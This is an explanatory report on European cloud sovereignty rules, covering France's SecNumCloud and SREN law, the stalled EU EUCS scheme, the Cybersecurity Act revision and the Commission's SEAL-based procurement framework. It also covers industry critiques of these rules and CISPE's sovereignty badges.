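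In May 2024, parliament wrote the principle into Article 31 of the law on securing and regulating the digital space (the SREN law). The article covers data that is subject to legal secrecy or that the state needs for its essential tasks, but only if a breach would threaten public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or intellectual property. A list of police informants, for example, would clearly qualify.

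The law took more than two years to come fully into effect. A decree that applied from 17 April 2026 named six public interest groups, bodies that pool public and sometimes private resources, to which the duty would extend. Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026) lists the digital health agency among them. An order of 12 August, in force since 22 August, approved SecNumCloud 3.2 as the technical standard, according to Clubic's *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (2026). The authorities would also accept a European certificate they judge equivalent. France has pressed for the EU scheme to include comparable protection against foreign law.

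The duty applies to the state, its agencies and the named groups, and only when they use a private provider. Article 31 leaves out local authorities, so the duty wouldn't cover a city tax office. A committee of the Assemblée nationale has approved a bill to extend similar requirements to local authorities. Separately, operators of vital services such as energy and transport must use SecNumCloud for any critical system they put in the cloud, as Strubel told the inquiry.

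Article 31 also lets a state body request a temporary exemption for a project that was already under way. The minister responsible and the prime minister must approve it, and it can last no longer than 18 months after an acceptable service becomes available in France. The maximum length therefore depends on what counts as acceptable, and a ministry that needs a specialised tool can argue that no qualified provider offers it.

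### The health data platform

France's best-known test of these rules is the Health Data Hub, a public body set up in 2019 to give researchers access to the country's medical data. It chose Microsoft's Azure cloud, which offered more of the tools it wanted than French competitors did. Privacy groups and open-source companies challenged the arrangement in court. In October 2020 a judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, refused to suspend the platform but acknowledged that American authorities might obtain data from Microsoft. The health minister promised to move the platform to another provider within two years.

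The move didn't happen in that time, and the dispute over using a powerful American service delayed the work that the service was supposed to speed up. The national health insurance fund was reluctant to send a full copy of its database, which covers nearly everyone in France, to a system hosted by Microsoft. In early 2022 the government withdrew its request to the privacy authority for permission to host the copy there, and researchers had to seek data project by project.

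In December 2023 the privacy authority approved a smaller health database on Azure for three years. It regretted the choice of provider but accepted that no European alternative could meet the project's needs soon enough. French law had long required hosts of health data to hold a certificate called HDS, but it doesn't cover protection against foreign law. A host owned by an American company can hold the certificate and keep the data in Europe.

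The SREN law named the platform. In a circular of 5 February 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu confirmed that particularly sensitive health data should be hosted on SecNumCloud services, and the platform is expected to move to a qualified host by the end of 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Lecornu Circular Of 5 February 2026 Reaffirms The Requirement For SecNumCloud* (2026). The circular ranks digital sovereignty second among the state's aims in buying digital services, after operational performance. Under that ranking, Azure might well have been chosen in 2019, when few qualified services existed.

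### S3NS, Bleu and American software

S3NS is a French company that Thales, the defence and electronics group, set up with Google to run Google's cloud software in France. ANSSI qualified it on 17 December 2025, and the agency's *Décision de qualification d’un service* covers its infrastructure, platform and container services (a container packages a program with the components it needs to run). S3NS also has a part in the European Commission's cloud contracts.

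Google supplies the software, but S3NS operates the servers and decides who has access. As Strubel argued in Clubic's *Le patron de l'ANSSI répond aux critiques sur la qualification SecNumCloud*, Google therefore couldn't comply with an American order for a customer's files. Google also can't simply switch off a customer's service.

S3NS's weak point is Google's daily updates. A malicious one could in theory copy data or shut down the system. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that teams in France have the source code and can inspect and test each update before installing it. He conceded that reading code doesn't reveal every flaw, but said S3NS checks Google's updates far more carefully than most French offices check Microsoft's, which install almost automatically.

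The other danger is that American sanctions or export controls stop the updates. LeMagIT reports that S3NS and Bleu could keep running for six to twelve months without them, though Strubel warned that security deteriorates quickly. SecNumCloud requires the provider to be able to keep the service going, but it doesn't require anyone in Europe to be able to take over developing Google's software.

Critics regard this as a fatal gap. Sylvain Rutten, a French cloud consultant, called the result a "cloud of obedience" in January 2026, on the day Strubel published his defence. He wrote that French capital and data centres matter little if American companies supply the critical components, support and updates.

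Strubel answered that SecNumCloud has never meant that a cloud has no dependencies. Every European cloud, including those of providers with no American partner, uses processors, operating systems or databases that Europeans don't fully control. Open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. He argued that no company or state could maintain a whole cloud's software alone, and that much of the code sits on American sites such as GitHub. Stéfane Fermigier, who runs a French open-source company, considers this too pessimistic about Europe's developers, who are numerous but scattered and get little support from public authorities.

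Strubel and Rutten are partly answering different questions. S3NS offers strong protection against an order to hand over data and against the sudden closure of one customer's account. It would give customers a few months to move elsewhere in a long American embargo. A provider using open-source software would also suffer in an embargo, but it could keep and modify its existing code and share the work with others. S3NS depends on Google for future versions of its core software. Strubel is right that the difference is one of degree, but it could be large over several years.

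Bleu, the Orange and Capgemini company that runs Microsoft's cloud and office software, is not as far along. It reached J0 in April 2025 and J1 in November 2025. It obtained ISO 27001 and HDS certifications in August 2026 but was still working towards SecNumCloud when it announced them, according to ChannelNews' *Bleu obtient les certifications ISO 27001 et HDS*. French ministries can't rely on Bleu to meet the new duty for particularly sensitive data until it qualifies.

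### Germany, Spain and Italy

Other large EU countries also require security checks for many public cloud contracts. Their main schemes focus on how well the provider protects its systems, and much less on who owns it.

| Scheme | Is it compulsory? | Who checks the provider? | Is there an ownership test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: SecNumCloud | For the most sensitive data of state bodies using private providers | An authorised assessment body, then ANSSI | Yes: 24% and 39% caps |
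| Germany: C5 | For federal bodies using outside cloud services, and for much health data | An independent auditor, often an accounting firm | No, but the provider must disclose where it operates and which laws apply |
| Spain: ENS | For public bodies and the companies that serve them | An accredited certification body at the medium and high levels; self-assessment at the basic level | No |
| Italy: cloud qualification | For cloud services that public bodies buy | ACN, the national cybersecurity agency | No general cap, though the rules get stricter as data becomes more sensitive |

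Germany's BSI introduced C5 in 2016 as a catalogue of security criteria. The provider hires an auditor, who reports either on whether the provider's controls were suitable on a given date or on whether they worked over several months. BSI doesn't award a certificate, so the customer uses the report to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. AWS, Microsoft and Google all have C5 reports.

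France and Germany differ widely on who may host health data. Since July 2024, German law has required a C5 report for cloud services that process patients' data. It allows processing in the EU or in countries whose privacy protection the European Commission considers adequate, as long as the company has an establishment in Germany. An American provider can therefore host data in Germany that the French government would not let it host. In a written reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said it doesn't accept C5 as equivalent to SecNumCloud.

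Spain's ENS covers the security of all public-sector computing, not just cloud services. Public bodies classify each system as basic, medium or high according to the damage a failure would do, and medium and high systems need an outside audit at least every two years. In Italy, public bodies classify their data as ordinary, critical or strategic, then choose a cloud service qualified for that level. American providers hold approvals under both schemes. Italy also set up a National Strategic Hub for its most sensitive systems, run by a company whose owners include the telecom operator TIM and the defence group Leonardo. Some of the hub's services use American cloud software under Italian management, an approach similar to that of S3NS.

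Germany has since begun to address sovereignty separately. At the April 2026 hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain, the French inquiry's rapporteur, described BSI criteria that use scales and several levels of control, whereas SecNumCloud has a single pass mark. Strubel found such scores useful for measuring how heavily a service depends on foreign suppliers. But he argued that protection against foreign law is either present or absent, and that a service can score well while remaining fully exposed if this protection counts for only a small part of the total. He would use certification for the major risks and a score for the rest. This is a strong objection to averaging everything into one score, but a graded scheme could meet it by setting a minimum for legal exposure that no other result can offset.

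## Why has the EU's cloud certification scheme still not been adopted?

EUCS, the planned EU certificate for cloud services, is stuck because member states disagree about what it should test. Some want it to cover only technical security, while others also want it to cover who owns the provider and which governments can give it orders. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has written several drafts since 2020. Some of them kept American-controlled providers out of the top grade, but the last known draft, from March 2024, removed that restriction. None has reached a final vote. In 2026 the European Commission proposed to keep certificates technical and put the sovereignty requirements in the Cloud and AI Development Act.

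### How a certification scheme becomes law

Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the Commission asks ENISA to prepare a scheme. ENISA sets up a working group of outside experts, consults the public and writes a draft. It then asks for the opinion of the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, made up of officials from the national certification authorities. ENISA must take "utmost account" of the group's opinion, but it may disagree, and it may send its draft to the Commission even if the group gives no opinion.

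The Commission can then turn the draft into an implementing regulation, a binding measure that fills in the details of an existing law. A separate committee of national officials must first approve the regulation by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states that together have more than 35% of the population can block a scheme. The European Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but has no vote.

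Even an uncontested scheme takes years to adopt. The European Commission requested its first one, which covers products such as smart cards and secure chips, in 2019 and adopted it in 2024. When the Commission described its plans in early 2026, schemes for digital identity wallets and managed security services were still in preparation, and work on the cloud scheme and a 5G scheme had stopped. At the first scheme's pace, EUCS would have been ready in 2024, so the slow procedure explains much of the delay up to then but little of the delay since.

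### Basic, substantial and high

The Cybersecurity Act defines three assurance levels, which differ in the attackers a service should withstand and in how closely someone checks it.

| Level | What the service should withstand | Minimum check | Who evaluates or certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known, basic risks | A review of the technical documents | An accredited assessment body, or the provider itself if the scheme allows it |
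| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | A search for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests that the security functions work | An accredited assessment body |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same, plus attempts by testers to break in | The national certification authority, or an assessment body acting with its approval |

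A city tax office could use these levels to judge how well a cloud provider protects its data from theft, but they would be little help in judging how exposed that data is to American warrants.

Certification would be voluntary for providers, but some customers might have to use certified services. Skadden's *Latest draft of the European cybersecurity certification scheme* (2023) notes that NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, lets member states require important organisations, including energy companies, hospitals and banks, to use only certified services. If a government required its hospitals to use services certified at the "high" level, a provider that couldn't reach that level would lose them as customers.

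EUCS would also displace national schemes. Under the 2019 law, when a European scheme covers the same services as a national one, the national scheme stops having effect on a date set by the implementing regulation. Certificates already issued remain valid until they expire, but governments may not create new schemes for those services. National security remains the responsibility of member states, so France could probably have kept SecNumCloud for some purposes, but it would have had a weaker case for keeping it for ordinary health or administrative data.

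This explains much of the deadlock. For France, an EUCS without protection against foreign law could be worse than no EUCS, because it might remove protection that France already had. A country that relied on American providers and had no such national rules could be worse off under an EUCS that included them. Both could therefore accept a delay more easily than the other side's text.

### What each draft required

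Work on the scheme began at the end of 2019, and ENISA published the first draft in December 2020, according to Hogan Lovells' *EUCS*. The draft set technical requirements at the three levels and required providers to disclose where they stored and processed data. It had no ownership test, so a service like AWS's European Sovereign Cloud could have applied for the "high" level.

The conditions on headquarters and data location came later, in drafts that circulated among governments from 2022 and were leaked. Inside Privacy's *Implications of the EU cybersecurity scheme for cloud services* explains that the conditions could have barred non-EU providers from offering European customers services at the "high" level. Storing the data in Frankfurt would no longer have been enough for AWS, whose headquarters are in Seattle.

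By May 2023 the drafters had narrowed the rule by creating a grade above "high", called "high+", for services that only EU-based companies operate and that no entity from outside the EU effectively controls. Euractiv obtained this version, and IAPP's *New draft EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services under review* summarises its report. AWS's German subsidiaries would have failed the test because Amazon controls them.

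An American company could still have taken part as a junior partner. VnExpress' *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme, document shows*, a copy of a Reuters story, describes a 2023 draft that would have required American technology companies to enter a joint venture with an EU-based company and to store and process customers' data in the EU. Bleu, the French-owned company that runs Microsoft's software, is roughly this kind of arrangement.

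*European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2024), published by R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes how the drafters weakened the sovereignty requirements further. After protests from governments and industry, they limited the duty to keep data in the EU to the "high+" level and considered admitting "trusted foreign cloud providers" to that level. Their draft of 22 March 2024 dropped the sovereignty requirements altogether. A provider seeking the "high" level would instead supply an attestation, a formal statement about the company that a third party would verify. AWS could again have reached the top level, and the tax office would have had to decide for itself whether American ownership mattered.

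That draft leaked too. On 4 April, Reuters' *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme, document shows* (2024) reported that the text no longer required providers to be independent of non-EU law. An industry letter from the same month, now in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomed the deletion of the annex containing the conditions and the return to three levels. It also requested a meeting with the official addressed before the certification group met again, possibly on 15 April.

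R Street's *Cybersecurity Score* (2024) said the group might give its opinion in May or June, but the group didn't. Europeans elected a new Parliament in June, and a new Commission took office in December. Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, identifies the March text as version 1.0.413 in *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations* and describes it as on hold "for multiple reasons". According to Marcelin, member states failed to agree on the requirements for a sovereign cloud. In 2025, a committee of the European Parliament also noted that the discussions had brought no results.

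The European Banking Federation and other financial groups also objected to the secrecy of the process. They complained in their *Joint Statement on EUCS* (2023) that the only public consultation had taken place in 2021, before the sovereignty requirements existed. Officials had never published the later versions, so banks and hospitals had to comment on leaked copies of a rule that might decide which suppliers they could use.

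### The dispute over ownership and location

France wanted EUCS to match SecNumCloud and led the governments in favour of the conditions. Italy and Spain supported it for much of the negotiation. In July 2024 the French privacy authority publicly asked for the conditions to be restored at the top certification level.

In April 2024, a group of cloud providers and users that included Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange also asked for harmonised requirements against unlawful foreign access, but only at the scheme's highest level and for the most sensitive data. Their appeal, published in Global Security Mag's *EUCS* (2024), also stressed that the scheme was voluntary. Under their version, a shop or a software start-up could have kept using AWS as before.

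Smaller technology firms also had a commercial interest. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Changes to the EU Cloud Services Cybersecurity Certification Scheme put EU citizens’ data at risk* argues that the conditions would protect sensitive data and encourage European providers to develop trustworthy services. It objects that the 2024 draft favours overseas providers by dropping the requirement to store data in the EU. That objection is weaker than the one about foreign law, because AWS, Microsoft and Google could have met a storage requirement with their existing European data centres.

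Eurosmart makes a better case for "high+". A certificate that covered foreign demands for data would help customers comply with the GDPR and the Data Act. Without "high+", a provider that an American court can compel to hand over data could get the same top certificate as one that it can't. The attestation in the 2024 draft would have reduced this problem for customers who read it carefully, but many would probably look only at the grade.

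The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the opposing governments. They worried that the conditions would shut out capable suppliers, and they wanted ministers to debate the choice openly instead of leaving it to technical officials. American technology companies, which stood to lose the most, made similar points. In the Bundestag lobby register's *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services* (2024), BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, warned of restrictions on providers and less choice for European customers.

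The opposition from European customers is harder to dismiss as self-interest. The financial groups that signed the EBF statement said the European cloud market was unlikely to meet their demand in either quantity or quality. A bank may run fraud detection, trading systems and customer databases on one provider's tools, and moving them to a European provider with fewer services could take years and introduce new faults. The industry letter in the Bundestag lobby register similarly claimed that dropping the headquarters rule would give European industry access to the best security products.

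The harm "high+" would have done depended on how many customers would have needed it, which nobody knew. Few banks would have had reason to complain if governments had required it only for police informants' files and military plans. But the shortage of European services could have become serious if regulators had gradually required it for payments, hospitals and power grids. NIS2 left that decision largely to 27 governments, so opponents could reasonably fear a broad rule even though supporters sincerely promised a narrow one.

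Leaving the ownership conditions to each member state might have satisfied France, but it would have left in place the kind of obstacle that EUCS, as a common certificate, was supposed to remove. A provider could have held the EU's top grade and still been unable to sell to a French ministry.

### Can a technical law carry political conditions?

Opponents also doubted that the conditions were legal. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) describes this as a dispute over whether cloud certification should extend beyond technical requirements to "strategic risks". The 2019 law doesn't mention the nationality of a provider's shareholders, but each side can find support in it.

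The supporters can point to one of the objectives that the law sets for every scheme, which is to protect data against unauthorised access and disclosure. If a provider gives a European hospital's files to American investigators without a valid basis in European law, that disclosure is arguably unauthorised even if a court ordered it, just as a hacker's access would be. On this reading, a provider's exposure to foreign law is a security weakness like any other, and its ownership is evidence of that exposure.

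Opponents can answer that the Commission would be using a power meant for details to make a political choice. EU law reserves the essential elements of a policy for the legislature, the Parliament and the Council. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders, which the Council had adopted as an implementing measure, partly because it found that they involved political choices only the legislature could make.

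An ownership condition looks like a choice of that kind, because it weighs the secrecy of data against trade, competition and the supply of services. EUCS is voluntary, which makes the intrusion smaller, but NIS2 weakens that defence. The opponents probably have the better argument on ownership caps, but their argument on disclosure is weaker, since a duty to tell customers which laws apply excludes no provider. The question is still open because a court can rule on a scheme only after the Commission adopts one.

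International trade law added to the doubts. The EU has opened many government contracts to foreign bidders under the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. Microsoft cited that agreement when it urged the Commission not to discriminate against non-EU companies in the Act, according to Marcelin. A voluntary certificate doesn't breach the agreement by itself, but a public buyer could breach it by requiring a grade that American-controlled companies couldn't obtain, unless a security exception justified the requirement.

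### The 2026 revision of the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 law with a new one, usually called the Cybersecurity Act 2 or CSA2. On certification it largely took the opponents' side. Schemes would address only technical risks and would remain voluntary unless another EU or national law made them compulsory, as Cullen International explains. A separate part of the law would deal with risks from suppliers' home countries.

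The revision would also speed up the work by normally requiring ENISA to deliver a draft scheme within a year of the Commission's request. ENISA would be responsible for keeping adopted schemes up to date. Organisations could certify their "cyber posture", meaning how well they manage security as a whole, and use the certificate to show that they comply with NIS2. The Commission also wants to raise ENISA's budget by more than 75%.

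A deadline would help with drafting delays, but it wouldn't make governments agree. ENISA delivered its first EUCS draft about a year after the request, and the dispute between governments began afterwards. CSA2 tries to resolve the dispute by removing the contested subject from certification.

The industry is split over whether certification should cover sovereignty. The German digital association Bitkom (2026) wants certification to stay voluntary and purely technical, and cites EUCS as an example of the current system's lack of transparency. In *Cybersecurity is precondition for sovereignty*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomes the new supply-chain rules but regrets that certificates would not cover sovereignty. It argues that small European firms would have no official way to prove an advantage that their customers increasingly ask for. The Act's assurance levels could provide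 one if the legislature adopts them.

### Rules for high-risk suppliers

The separate part of CSA2 deals with foreign interference in the supply of digital technology. If European governments feared, for example, that a foreign state could use equipment in power grids to cause a blackout, the Commission or a group of at least three member states could request a joint risk assessment. If the assessment pointed to a serious and lasting problem with a particular country, the Commission could assess that country and formally designate it as a cybersecurity concern. It could then list suppliers based in or controlled from that country as high-risk.

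Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2* explains that important organisations might have to stop using a listed supplier's components in key systems and remove those already installed. The supplier would also lose its European cybersecurity certificates and could not obtain new ones. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from the list's publication to remove the supplier's components from the key parts of their networks.

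These rules grew out of the EU's long argument over Chinese telecom equipment, especially Huawei's. In 2020 the EU gave member states voluntary advice on risky 5G suppliers, but by most accounts fewer than half acted on it. In theory the Commission could have designated the United States as well, which would have put AWS and Microsoft at risk of being listed. But China was widely understood to be the target, and CSA2 was never a realistic way to settle the dispute over American cloud providers.

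The supplier rules soon met a legal objection much like the one against EUCS. *Building on shaky foundations*, by the law firm CMS, accepts that the certification rules serve the EU's internal market because they replace differing national requirements. It treats the supplier rules as different in kind because they judge companies and countries on non-technical grounds. National security is the responsibility of member states, and several of them asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the power to adopt the supplier rules.

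A pending case brought by Elisa, a telecom operator in Estonia that challenged a decision against its use of Huawei equipment, has strengthened their doubts. An advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, concluded that the EU cannot determine what a member state needs for its own security, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. Her opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they follow it, governments will find it easier to argue that decisions about risky suppliers are theirs to make.

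Member states have since been softening the proposal. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G* reports that in September 2026 they suggested a more flexible deadline for removing equipment, one that would consider the risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available. At the end of November they reportedly dropped the plan to designate whole countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, attributes the change to fear that China would retaliate against European trade.

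Individual companies such as Huawei could still face restrictions. But Kitson (2026) notes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* that the abandoned rule could have applied to any non-EU country, so dropping it also removes the only way CSA2 might have let the Commission act against a country because of its laws. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the final text of CSA2.

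### Whether EUCS can restart

In its June 2026 proposal for the Act, the European Commission again limited certificates to technical security but promised that work on EUCS "will resume". It had made almost the same promise in January, when it called the scheme "set up for a successful conclusion". In June it added that a finished EUCS could serve as evidence of cybersecurity for services seeking recognition under the Act. By early December 2026, no new draft was publicly known, and neither ENISA nor the Commission had announced a date for one.

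The Commission's plan could work because it offers both camps something. The Netherlands and the banks would get a technical certificate open to American companies, and France would get protection against foreign law through the Act. Because the Parliament and the Council would adopt the Act openly as legislation, the plan would also answer the objection that officials were making political choices in an implementing measure.

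But France has little reason to accept a purely technical EUCS until it knows what the final Act will contain. If negotiators weaken the assurance levels, France could ask again for ownership conditions in EUCS, at least until CSA2 rules them out. The Commission could reduce that risk by writing the EUCS regulation to replace only the technical part of national schemes. France could then keep its ownership caps in national law, but a provider that wanted to serve every European government would still face more than one set of rules.

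## How did the Commission score sovereignty when buying its own cloud services?

Under its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, the Commission required bids to meet a minimum level of sovereignty in each of eight categories, then used a weighted score to compare those that did. In April 2026 it awarded contracts worth up to €180 million on this basis to four groups. Three develop their own technology, while the fourth relies on Google's. The framework doesn't bind other buyers, and its grades are separate from the Union assurance levels in the Act.

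### Eight categories and five levels

Evaluators using the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) give each bid a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) in every category. The categories range from ownership and legal exposure to the origin of components and energy use.

| Level | Which law applies? | Who has control? |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Only non-EU law | Non-EU parties, exclusively |
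| SEAL-1 | EU law formally, but it is hard to enforce | Non-EU parties, exclusively |
| SEAL-2 | Enforceable EU law | Non-EU parties keep indirect control, and the service depends on them in important ways |
| SEAL-3 | Enforceable EU law | Non-EU parties keep marginal control |
| SEAL-4 | Only EU law | The EU, completely, with no critical foreign dependencies |

These definitions leave a lot to the evaluators' judgment. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explained them in more practical terms. If a foreign supplier cuts off a SEAL-2 service, the service keeps running but gets no more updates or security patches. SEAL-3 requires a guarantee that the service can continue fully. On legal exposure, SEAL-2 allows the provider to isolate the service in a separate company, and some exposure to export controls may remain. SEAL-3 requires complete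 insulation from non-EU law.

Bidders filled in a questionnaire and supplied evidence, which the evaluators checked along with the bidders' public documents. The guidance counts 43 questions, although the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), a notice published the same day, refers to 48 criteria. Nine questions dealt only with the companies involved. Another 19 applied separately to each technical layer, such as storage, networking and user login, so a bidder with European storage and an American login system would have to declare the login system too.

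A bid's overall SEAL is its lowest result in any category. For this tender the Commission set the minimum at SEAL-2.

### The weighted score

The sovereignty score uses the same answers. In each category, the evaluators divide the points a bid earned by the maximum available, then multiply the result by the category's weight. The score is the sum of the eight results:

Sovereignty score = Σ (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

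Suppose two companies bid. Alder is European-owned and has a modest technical offer. Birch has better security, documentation and tools, but an American group controls it. The weights below are the Commission's, but the results are invented.

| Category | Weight | Alder's share of points | Birch's share of points | Alder's SEAL | Birch's SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | 80% | 40% | 3 | 2 |
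| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 90% | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 60% | 90% | 2 | 3 |
| Operational | 15% | 60% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 40% | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| Technology | 15% | 60% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 60% | 90% | 2 | 3 |
| Environment | 5% | 40% | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| **Overall** | **100%** | **61 out of 100** | **65 out of 100** | **2** | **1** |

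Birch has a higher score than Alder, even though it received almost no points for legal protection. Its legal exposure puts it eight points behind Alder, but its better supply chain alone makes up four of them. A bidder that scored zero in the legal category would lose only ten points.

Birch cannot benefit because it has only SEAL-1 in the legal category, which is below the minimum level, so the Commission would reject its bid whatever its score. The Commission also uses this to justify giving legal exposure half the weight of the supply chain, since the tender already contained significant safeguards on law and security.

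The protection depends on where the buyer sets the minimum. Suppose Birch's parent moved the service into a separate European company, and the evaluators accepted this as SEAL-2. Birch would then pass and still lead Alder by at least four points. It might not win a contract, because the sovereignty score is only part of the quality mark, but its legal exposure would no longer disqualify it.

The framework lets buyers require SEAL-3 in the legal category, which they would need to do if they wanted protection from American warrants. That minimum would fully address the objection to overall scores that ANSSI's Vincent Strubel raised at the French inquiry, but the Commission's SEAL-2 minimum does so only partly.

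### Who won the contracts

The European Commission's *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (2025) announced the tender on 10 October 2025. The tender was open to companies already registered in the Commission's cloud purchasing system, and the Commission planned to choose up to four of them by February 2026. It announced the winners on 17 April.

Three of the four winning bids reached SEAL-3 and the fourth reached SEAL-2, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). The SEAL-3 bids came from Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and Clever Cloud; StackIT, which belongs to the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl; and Scaleway, part of the French telecom group Iliad. The SEAL-2 bid came from a group led by the Belgian operator Proximus. Proximus uses services from the Luxembourg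 company Clarence, the French AI developer Mistral, and S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's cloud software.

Reuters' *EU Commission awards 180 million euro cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) gives the contract period as six years, so spending would average at most €30 million a year. French public bodies ordered almost three times as much through UGAP's cloud catalogue in 2025. The tender matters more as a model for other buyers than for its size. The Commission published a calculator with the framework, and a city tax office, for example, could use it in its own tender and change the points to suit its needs.

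The Proximus award was the most disputed because it let American technology into a tender for sovereign services. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) interpreted it as a decision that European operation can make up for foreign technology. The European Commission defended the choice, saying that non-European technology "can meet the minimum level of sovereignty required" if it is operated within a strict framework.

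The Commission also claimed that no third party outside the EU could block any of the winners. This is overstated for Proximus, because an American export ban could still stop Google's updates to S3NS, a risk that the Commission accepts at SEAL-2 in its guidance. Proximus nevertheless advertises its offer as "fully sovereign", a description that the Commission reserves for services two levels higher on its scale.

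The Commission rated Scaleway above the Proximus group, which includes S3NS, but SecNumCloud would reverse that order. S3NS already held the French qualification when the Commission announced the awards, and Scaleway did not. Dependence on foreign technology counts more heavily against a service under SEAL than under SecNumCloud. The Commission's announcement gives no results by category, but the Proximus group's lower level is likely due to Google's software. A ministry could reasonably prefer S3NS if it worried mainly about American warrants, or Scaleway if it worried about a long embargo.

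### "The impossible with the irrelevant"

The best-known criticism of the framework came from CISPE, a trade association that had 38 cloud providers as members, according to TechRadar's *EU efforts to reduce reliance on US hyperscalers under fire*. Two weeks after the tender opened, CISPE complained in *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) that the score "averages the impossible with the irrelevant". It argued that full European control over every hardware component was impossible, and that vague factors such as "assurances against change of control" gave customers little information. It compared sovereign services to organic food, which either qualifies for the label or doesn't.

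CISPE was right about the hardware, as the European Commission conceded in its June guidance. The Commission said SEAL-4 wasn't relevant today because Europe depends on foreign chips and other equipment. It suggested relaxing the level, at least temporarily, to distinguish better between providers. Currently, a provider that a foreign rival could easily buy may get the same SEAL-3 rating as one that is well protected against a takeover.

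But an impossible criterion does little harm to a ranking, because if no bidder can earn the points for European chips, every bidder's score falls by the same amount. CISPE's complaint about irrelevant criteria is more serious, because foreign companies can earn points for investing in Europe or joining EU projects. CISPE predicted that most European providers would therefore score lower than the hyperscalers. But investment and EU projects are only two of six factors in a category worth 15% of the score, so they could produce that result only if the bids were otherwise close.

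The award doesn't show whether the prediction was right. No hyperscaler won a contract in its own name, but the Commission's announcement doesn't include the winners' scores or the losing bidders' names. The minimum level may have excluded some high-scoring American services, just as it excluded Birch.

CISPE's statement doesn't discuss that minimum. The Next Web attributes to CISPE and other critics the objection that the low weight for legal jurisdiction could let well-resourced foreign companies score highly enough to qualify. That objection also leaves out the minimum. The SEAL alone decides whether a bid qualifies, so a high score can only help a foreign-controlled company that has already passed.

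The European Commission's guidance likewise says that the SEAL takes precedence over the score. In its April announcement, the Commission said that sovereignty had been difficult to require in procurement without the framework because nobody could measure it. That is a fair reason to publish criteria, but it doesn't show that a single total adds much to the eight separate results.

Stéfane Fermigier, the French open-source entrepreneur who disputed Strubel's view of European developers, was more positive about the framework. In *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal* (2025), he found a "striking convergence" between the Commission's criteria and those of EuroStack, an industry initiative that wants public bodies to buy European technology.

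After using the framework, the Commission also found that checking bidders' claims about themselves took its staff a great deal of work, and it wants more standard questions and evidence. A small city would find the checking even harder. The Commission promised an updated version in April, but arc42's *EU CSF*, a reference page for software architects, still gives the October 2025 text as the published framework.

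### CISPE's badges

In April 2026, CISPE introduced its own measure, which offers two pass-or-fail badges, Sovereign and Resilient (CISPE, 2026). Providers could at first declare their own services compliant, with independent certification due to follow within six months. ITPro's *New framework allows EU firms to check if 'sovereign' cloud services are truly sovereign* reports that they had declared more than 40 services by the launch. CISPE's scheme therefore began by relying on companies' own statements, a practice that had caused the Commission a lot of work.

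For the Sovereign badge, CISPE requires the provider to have its head office in a chosen area, such as the EU, and to be free of control from outside it. CISPE sets no fixed cap on foreign shares, so a passive 25% stake that would fail SecNumCloud might be acceptable. Other conditions are stricter than SecNumCloud's. Nobody outside the area may have the technical means to reach critical data, even for supervised support. Directors and executives must not be subject to conflicting foreign laws through their nationality, so a director with American citizenship could disqualify a provider.

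The provider may use foreign software, but critical components must not contain a remote off switch, and the provider needs a tested plan for moving to an alternative. For some specialised tools, such as those that filter out attacks on a website, a basic substitute is enough.

Providers choose which area their badge covers, and it doesn't have to be in Europe, so buyers have to check. An American company could in principle earn a Sovereign badge for the United States, which would not protect a European tax office from American warrants.

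The Resilient badge is for services with foreign elements. According to CISPE, the provider must be legally established in the chosen area and keep its critical assets there. A European subsidiary of an American group could meet both conditions. Customers also get control of their encryption keys and a way to move the service to another provider. CISPE considers this control "comparable" to that of a sovereign service, but that overstates the customer's control when the service has to read the data it processes. Moving to another provider after a shutdown also takes time. Francisco Mingorance, CISPE's secretary general, acknowledged the risk of disruption when he compared the Resilient badge to run-flat tyres and the Sovereign badge to puncture-proof ones.

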